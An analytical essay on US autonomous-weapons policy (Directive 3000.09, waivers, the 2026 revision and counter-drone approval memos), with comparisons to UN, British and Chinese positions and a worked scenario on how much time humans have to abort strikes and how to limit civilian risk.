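The directive doesn't define "time-critical" or "local". A missile that arrives 31 seconds after crossing the radar horizon is clearly time-critical. A lone drone that appears 3 km away, flying at 25 m/s, takes two minutes to arrive, which gives an operator ample time to approve the shot. But the exemption depends on the weapon's intended use, so a gun bought to defend against massed attacks remains exempt even when its crew leaves it in automatic mode for a single slow drone. Commanders therefore need a separate rule for when to switch modes.

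Distance also makes supervision difficult. A networked launcher may be far from the base it defends, so the supervisor may be watching a picture from sensors many kilometres away. Losing the link then matters as much as it does for a drone.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels is looser. It also requires a supervisor and materiel targets, but it does not mention time-critical attacks or local defence. It clearly covers shooting down a missile aimed at a robot. If an advancing robot's software selects an enemy lorry that might be carrying anti-tank weapons, the robot's owners could also call that defence, though the lorry's driver would reasonably see it as an attack. The exemption makes most sense for incoming projectiles, which have nobody inside, but the text does not limit it to them.

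### What the "semi-autonomous" label saves

A drone needs no senior review if all it does when its link fails is continue to its selected target. If the same drone also has a search mode, it needs three approvals before development and three more before fielding. The rule has the good effect of giving developers in a hurry a reason to leave out the search mode.

The developer also has a reason to call a search "reacquisition". If an update lets the tracker look for a lost lorry for 5 minutes instead of 2 seconds, the drone may attack a different one. The developer can still use that label and say that hitting any other lorry would be a mistake.

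The service buying the drone makes much of this judgement itself. The working group can advise on whether a weapon needs senior review, but under the directive it does so when a service or agency asks. For a disputed drone, an independent engineer should therefore test what the tracker does after losing the target for 10 seconds, a minute and five minutes. The results would be better evidence than the drone's label of who selects the target.

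An approved autonomous weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so substantially that the old approval no longer covers it. "Substantially" is open to interpretation. Retraining a recognition program on a few more pictures of tanks probably wouldn't require new reviews, but adding civilian-type lorries to its target list should.

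### The waiver for urgent military need

Any of the three under secretaries, or the Vice Chairman, may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior reviews in a case of urgent military need. Ships and bases will rarely need a waiver for supervised missile defences, because these weapons are already exempt from the reviews. The waiver matters more for weapons meant to attack, defensive weapons with no supervisor, and guns that select people as targets.

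The waiver removes the senior approvals and the checks attached to them. It does not extend to the directive's separate requirements for realistic testing, trained operators and a legal review. The waiver clause also doesn't define urgent need or set a time limit, so a waiver could outlast the emergency.

Congress has added some oversight. According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, the Secretary of Defense must notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The same section requires existing reports to Congress on lethal autonomous weapons to also cover legal reviews.

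In 30 days, an army could launch 900 to 1,500 munitions before the committees heard about the waiver, at the rate of 30 to 50 a day that one Ukrainian specialist estimated for Russia's V2U. Under this rule, they would not be told about a weapon that a service had classed as semi-autonomous, because it needs no waiver.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

As of early December 2026, the new version that President Trump ordered in a June memorandum does not appear to be public, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the rules. The department may have missed the September deadline or issued the new version without publishing it.

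The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) outlines the revision only in general terms. It calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, which suggests fewer or faster reviews. It also requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and calls for an annual review of the directive.

It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. If the new directive applied this definition strictly to each attack, a munition that uses AI and has no data link would not meet it. The same munition might qualify if officials counted a software correction before the next launch as corrective action, though that correction would come too late to protect the bus passengers.

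The memorandum also says that companies must not be able to disable a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. A manufacturer could not keep a private remote stop for a weapon it had sold, so the armed forces have to control any emergency stop.

Public statements about the existing rules are unreliable. A Pentagon official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities, but the directive's text does not require this. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* rejected a similar claim that an Army colonel made in 2021 about the earlier version. According to the Bloomberg article on NDTV, the April 2026 targeting doctrine says that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous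 systems".

Michael Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the update, because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. That is a reasonable argument about malfunctions, but a reliable weapon could still hit a bus that pulls up after launch. Horowitz also wanted Congress to put human decisions about force into law. The Senate's defence bill, as it stood in June, would forbid using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but did not define those levels. It would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons, which might do more to expose a recurring fault.

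The main provisions to check in a new version are the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, the limit to materiel targets, the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, and the waiver. The law on notifying Congress applies to any successor directive, but if the new version abolished the senior reviews, officials would have nothing to waive and Congress would receive no notices.

The Pentagon wants its new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027 and is seeking acquisition powers for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If Congress does not legislate, the Secretary of Defense can delegate his existing powers, according to the memo. The 2023 directive covers every organisation in the department, so creating a new command would not by itself remove the senior reviews.

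### Faster approval for counter-drone weapons

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on 28 September 2026 to get counter-drone systems into use sooner. Under the new policy, approving officials must treat delay as an operational risk, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* lists the main changes:

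- Lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need.
- A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk.
- If tests point to low or manageable risk, officials will issue interim or conditional approvals while the longer-term paperwork continues.
- An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the military's counter-drone work.
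- If an official has not answered within 30 days, the requester must tell the Secretary's office.

These changes leave the senior reviews in Directive 3000.09 in place. But a supervised gun that shoots down drones over an American base will usually be exempt from those reviews already, so it is subject only to the ordinary safety and legal checks, which the memorandum speeds up. It may therefore be approved without senior review, after ten days of legal work and on the basis of another service's safety file.

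Some of this is sensible, because the Navy gains little by retesting a gun's safety catch that the Army has already shown to work. The risk is that officials will treat different uses as the same. A gun that is safe on a remote desert range may not be safe beside an airport, where friendly aircraft greatly outnumber hostile drones. As in the Patriot calculation, even a small error rate can then mean that most alarms are false. Officials should count air traffic around the site as part of the use, and treat a large difference in traffic as a material change.

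The rules now also discourage refusal, because an official who refuses must write an explanation. In a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November, Hegseth told officials to record a delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". Vincent (2026) notes in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that this copy also dropped a line about coordinating a fielding review with a particular deputy general counsel. Completed legal reviews now go to the department's General Counsel through the task force's legal adviser. The Pentagon did not immediately explain the change. It could be simple tidying, since the lawyers still receive the reviews, but the reviews now pass through the organisation responsible for removing delays.

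The memorandum leaves the rules on operational use unchanged, according to the Pentagon's announcement, carried in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. The memorandum may get guns to bases faster, but it gives their crews no new permission to fire.

### The Geneva elements and the dispute over a treaty

The American directive specifies who must approve a weapon, whereas the elements that the United Nations expert group adopted on 4 September 2026 leave each state to organise its own approvals. The elements set out what states should require of the weapon and its users, including limits on targets, area, duration and the number of engagements, as well as timely deactivation and self-destruction.

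The value of these measures depends on the weapon. Self-destruction matters most for a munition that finds no target, and deactivation for a robot that can fire again. A limit on the number of engagements adds nothing for a single munition, which explodes only once. But if a sentry gun mistakes a farmer for a soldier, requiring a person to re-arm it after each engagement could save others who walk past later. The American directive explicitly mentions time and area but does not limit the number of engagements.

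The November Review Conference extended the talks to 2028 but did not commit them to producing binding rules. The talks work by consensus, so a single state can block a treaty.

The General Assembly can vote instead. In November 2025, its First Committee, which handles disarmament, backed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it. Such a vote shows broad support for the talks, but it doesn't oblige the states with the most advanced weapons to accept limits.

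Supporters of a treaty, including the ICRC, argue that states interpret existing law too differently. Two armies could use the same two-hour search munition, but only one would think the munition needed a link. A treaty could settle that question before the munition becomes common. Supporters also fear that voluntary rules will weaken under military pressure, and the American drive for faster approval gives them some reason for that fear.

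Opponents reply that humanitarian law already applies to every weapon, and that a ban could forbid useful defences or weapons that are more accurate than the alternatives. They also doubt that anyone could verify compliance. This objection is hard to answer because a Kargu-2 looks the same from outside in either mode and its owner can quickly change the software. But states already accept rules on artillery use without inspections of every gun, and investigators can check settings and logs after an attack.

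The US directive on autonomous weapons separates supervised defence against missiles from weapons that select people as targets. A treaty could make a similar exception, which weakens the argument that it would prohibit useful defences. Negotiators would have to define this exception more tightly than the directive does, or "defence" could include an advancing robot's attack on a lorry.

### British and Chinese policy

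Britain, like the United States, allows human control to be exercised before launch. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires context-appropriate human involvement in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People may supervise the weapon in real time or set its operating limits in advance. The ministry gives the example of a ship facing hypersonic missiles, where a defensive system may have to fire before a person could react.

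A Harpy-type munition might satisfy that policy if its limits were tight enough, and so might a supervised naval gun. An assessor therefore can't tell from the policy whether a person can abort. The American directive adds a list of uses that do or don't need senior approval, which at least gives an outsider something definite to check.

China proposed a different distinction in a 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks. It would prohibit "unacceptable" weapons, which are lethal, operate without human control from start to finish, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and can learn to exceed human expectations. "Acceptable" weapons may be highly autonomous, but people must be able to suspend them at any time.

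If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, the Chinese paper's prohibition would cover very few weapons. Harpy would not be prohibited, because it looks for particular radar signals and does not teach itself new tasks. But it is not clearly acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it or call it off once it is out of contact. This kind of munition therefore falls between the paper's two categories. The paper is a negotiating position, and does not show which officials in the Chinese military approve a weapon or what they test.

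## Setting limits for a mission: one scenario, three weapons

None of these policies sets a number of minutes for a search or a minimum distance from a village, so someone has to work out those numbers for each mission. In France, a commander exercises "appropriate control", which varies with the importance of the system and the context, according to a French admiral quoted in Arab News' *‘A moral red line’?* Russia told a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference that states should choose the forms and methods of human control themselves, according to the United Nations transcript.

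An invented scenario is a good way to practise setting limits. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (Lopez Conte, 2026) catalogues realistic ones for the United Nations' disarmament research institute. The scenario below is simpler, and all its numbers are assumptions.

Three enemy armoured vehicles stand beside a road 800 m from a village where people still live. A commander could attack them with a drone that has terminal guidance, an autonomous munition with no data link, or a ground robot with a cannon. Fifteen seconds before the drone or munition is due to hit, or the robot is due to fire, a civilian bus comes round a bend towards the vehicles.

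### The bus comes into view

Adding up the time needed, as in "How to work out the seconds a human has", gives these results for the two weapons with a link:

| Step | Drone | Drone, operator watching others | Robot that has not fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator looks at another screen | 0 s | 6 s | 0 s |
| Noticing the bus | 4 s | 4 s | 4 s |
| Link to the operator | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Deciding | 5 s | 5 s | 5 s |
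| Link back to the weapon | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Turning away | 2 s | 2 s | None |
| Total | 12 s | 18 s | 10 s |
| Result | Succeeds with 3 s to spare | Fails by 3 s | Succeeds with 5 s to spare |

The drone's 3-second margin is thin because the 9 seconds the operator takes to notice and decide is an average. If individual times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 seconds, about one abort in six comes too late, even though the operator is watching only one drone.

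The 6-second delay is the longest a drone goes unwatched when one operator watches three drones in turn for 3 seconds each. With two drones, the longest delay is 3 seconds, which uses up the whole margin. In this scenario, each drone therefore needs its own operator for the last 15 seconds.

The abort command reaches the drone 5 seconds before impact, when the drone, flying at 25 m/s, is 125 m from the vehicles. If the operator is 5 km from the vehicles and a jammer as powerful as the operator's transmitter is beside them, the jamming signal at the drone is about 1,500 times as strong as the command. The 12-second total is therefore valid only if the link works despite this jamming, or if the drone trails a fibre-optic cable.

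No one can abort the munition. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person operating an autonomous weapon may not know when or where it will strike, so the crew may not know that the 15 seconds have started. If a scout reports the bus, the crew can only withhold the next munition.

For the robot, the choice between consent and veto matters more than the operator's speed. Under a veto rule, the gun fires unless someone tells it to hold, and that command takes 10 seconds. With the same 6-second distraction, it would take 16 seconds and arrive a second too late. Under a consent rule, the gun doesn't fire until the operator approves, so if the operator is distracted, the passengers survive without any command reaching the gun.

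### Limits for a munition nobody can recall

Suppose the crew doesn't know exactly where the armoured vehicles are, so it sends the munition to search. The munition covers 2 square km a minute for 10 minutes, or 20 square km. Each square kilometre contains on average 0.3 civilian vehicles that resemble armoured ones, such as tractors and large lorries. The munition therefore passes over 6 lookalikes. If the software has a 2% chance of wrongly matching each one, then:

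chance of at least one false match = 1 − 0.98⁶ ≈ 11%

If the crew limits the search to 2 minutes, the munition covers 4 square km and passes over an average of 1.2 lookalikes. The chance falls to 1 − 0.98^1.2, or about 2.4%.

The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. In practice, the same software may misread every tractor of one model. If all six lookalikes were that model, and there was a 2% chance that the software misread it, the chance of any false match would be only 2%. But if the software did misread that model, every munition with that software would misread all six tractors. The average number of false matches is the same in both cases, but when errors are shared, a crew that has launched ten munitions could destroy several tractors before anyone discovers the fault.

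The calculation also assumes that the search continues for the full time. If the munition finds a real armoured vehicle, it attacks and stops searching. Suppose one such vehicle is in the area, is equally likely to be anywhere along the search path, and always produces a match. The chance that a false match comes first is then about 6%, roughly half the original figure. If the vehicles have already driven away, the chance returns to 11%. The risk to civilians is therefore highest when the crew's intelligence is wrong and there is nothing lawful to attack.

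The inputs can be wrong too. If traffic triples on a market day, the 10-minute risk rises to about 30%. If dust or poor light raises the error rate from 2% to 10%, the 10-minute risk is 47% with normal traffic. With both problems, even the 2-minute search has a 32% chance of a false match.

A well-drawn search area can reduce risk as much as a short time limit while letting the munition search more ground. Suppose five of the six lookalikes are in the village or on the road, which together take up 4 of the 20 square km. If the crew excludes those 4 square km, the munition searches the other 16 in 8 minutes and passes over one lookalike. The risk is 2%, slightly lower than with the 2-minute limit, and the munition covers 80% of the original area.

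In this scenario, though, the armoured vehicles are beside the road. A search area that protected the bus would exclude them, so the commander would need another weapon. Allowing only military objectives by nature as targets, as the ICRC (2026) proposes, would not help either, because the munition can correctly identify an armoured vehicle and still kill the bus passengers beside it.

### Three weapons in four emergencies

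The table uses the scenario's figures. The drone's 2.5 seconds consist of half a second for the command to arrive and 2 seconds to turn away.

| Emergency | Weapon | Who can intervene | Until when | What to decide beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden or massed attack | Munition | Launch crew | Launch | Whether the loaded target profile and search area are right for today |
| | Drone | Operator, one drone at a time | 2.5 s before impact | How many drones one operator may release together |
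| | Robot | Operator | Before each burst | Whether the gun may ever fire without consent, and at what |
| Change at the target | Munition | Nobody after launch | Launch | Search area, time limit, and how recent the last check must be |
| | Drone | Operator | 2.5 s before impact | Where a diverted drone can crash |
| | Robot | Operator | Before each burst | Who watches the ground outside the gun camera's view |
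| Lost link | Munition | Nobody, with or without jamming | Launch | How an unsuccessful search ends |
| | Drone | Nobody while the link is down | When the link fails | Whether the drone continues or turns away |
| | Robot | Only someone with a cable or a switch on the machine | Before the next burst | That it halts and holds fire, and who then protects the troops |
| Malfunction or misidentification | Munition | Crew, for the next munition only | Next launch | How the crew will find out what the last one hit |
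| | Drone | Operator, if the video shows the mistake and the drone responds | 2.5 s before impact | What the operator must recognise before lock-on |
| | Robot | Operator, if the gun responds | Before the next burst | How to block the gun without using the faulty software |

### What the limits cost

Checking the road before an attack can put troops in danger. Two scouts on a hill may come under fire while watching for passengers who never arrive. A second drone could watch the road instead, if the unit has one to spare.

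The weapons also expose their crews in different ways. The munition's crew can launch it and drive away. A drone operator who keeps transmitting gives the enemy a signal to locate, and may have to stay put until impact. A robot needs people to bring it forward, reload it and recover it when it breaks down. Armoured vehicles may also outgun the robot, so although it gives its operator the most time, it may be the least likely of the three to complete the attack.

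FPV attacks also require many people. CSIS counted three to six for each attack, so ten simultaneous attacks would take 30 to 60. If one operator instead released ten circling drones to attack 20 seconds apart, the last would arrive three minutes after the first, and any surviving vehicles could scatter. A single crew could launch ten munitions much faster, but only because nobody would be watching them. The Pentagon's September memorandum on counter-drone weapons addresses part of this problem. According to ExecutiveGov, under the memorandum, delivering a system counts as a success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely, which requires enough people, permissions and training.

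Because of jamming, the unit must choose whether its drones continue or turn away when they lose the link. Suppose jammers cut the link in 40% of attacks. Suppose also that in 2% of attacks, with or without jamming, a bus appears too late for anyone to act on it before the link would fail. In 125 attacks, the link would fail 50 times, and a bus would appear in one of those 50. If the drones were set to continue, they would hit that bus. The unit could prevent this by setting them to turn away, but it would then lose all 50 attacks.

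If the armoured vehicles are parked, the unit can try again. If they are shelling a trench, the commander has a much better case for letting the drone continue after checking the road again.

If the vehicles are equally likely to be anywhere in the 20 square km, a 2-minute search reaches them only 20% of the time. It has about a fifth of the risk of a 10-minute search and a fifth of the chance of success. Five such searches in different places would carry nearly as much risk as one 10-minute search. Shorter searches reduce the risk to civilians for the same chance of success only if the crew has a good idea of where to look or checks for civilians before each launch. Spending money on finding the vehicles first may therefore protect more civilians than spending it on a better timer.

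For three parked vehicles that aren't firing, the drone is the best of the three weapons. It should have its own operator, linked by a cable or a well-tested radio, and it should turn away if the link fails. The munition is a poor choice beside a road that buses use.

### Questions before use

A commander should be able to answer these questions before an attack, and a reviewer should ask most of them before the weapon reaches a unit.

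1. Who chooses the object the weapon will hit, in the mode now set on it? The US Department of Defense wants interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, for example because they show which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. Stop if the crew's answer differs from the setting.

2. What is beside the target, and when did someone last look? In 2026 the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school beside an Iranian naval base that killed an estimated 120 children, NDTV reports. Its account does not link the strike to an autonomous weapon, but a correct match with a military target would not protect a school next door. Stop if civilians could have reached the target since the last check, or could reach it before impact, and nobody could act on their arrival.

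3. If the plan relies on an abort, does it still work with a slow operator? Use the 18 seconds in the table, not the 12. If the total is longer than the warning the operator can expect, the abort should not count as a safeguard, and the attack should stop unless the other limits are enough without it.

4. What happens when the link fails? Stop if nobody has tested the setting on this version of the software. Stop too if the weapon will continue towards a place civilians may enter and the target can wait.

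5. Where does the false-match rate come from? A rate from an empty desert range says little about farmland full of tractors. The American directive requires the services to monitor for changes in the operating environment that call for more testing. A buyer elsewhere may have to insist on the test data, since Human Rights Watch notes that the adopted Geneva text dropped explainability and traceability. Without a rate for similar terrain and traffic, a munition should not search where civilians may be.

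6. Can the software change the limits? The December draft from the GGE on LAWS would have states ensure that a system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention. Türkiye reads the agreed text as allowing autonomous navigation within parameters a person has authorised, according to the United Nations transcript. A detour around a jammer may count as navigation, but it must not take the munition over the village. Stop if the software can extend the search or leave the area.

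7. Can the person who sees the problem reach the person who can stop the weapon? A scout who sees the bus 15 seconds before impact has no time to go through two headquarters. If the scout is the main safeguard, the two need a direct channel, and they should test it before launch.

8. Does the person approving the attack have time to refuse? American forces engaged as many as 1,000 targets a day in Iran, according to a Geneva-based analyst quoted in Arab News. If ten officers were on duty around the clock and divided that number equally, each would have about 14 minutes per target. One officer alone would have 86 seconds. Stop if the approver has seen only the software's label and not the evidence behind it.

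9. How will the crew learn what the first weapon hit before it launches the second? The US Department of Defense's AI principles call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. For munitions with no link, that means withholding the rest. Unless a massed attack leaves no time, the crew should wait for an image of the first strike.

10. What happens if nobody attacks for an hour? If the answer is "very little", any serious doubt about the other nine should stop the attack. If the vehicles are killing people now, the commander can accept a thinner margin or an older test, but still cannot launch if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive.
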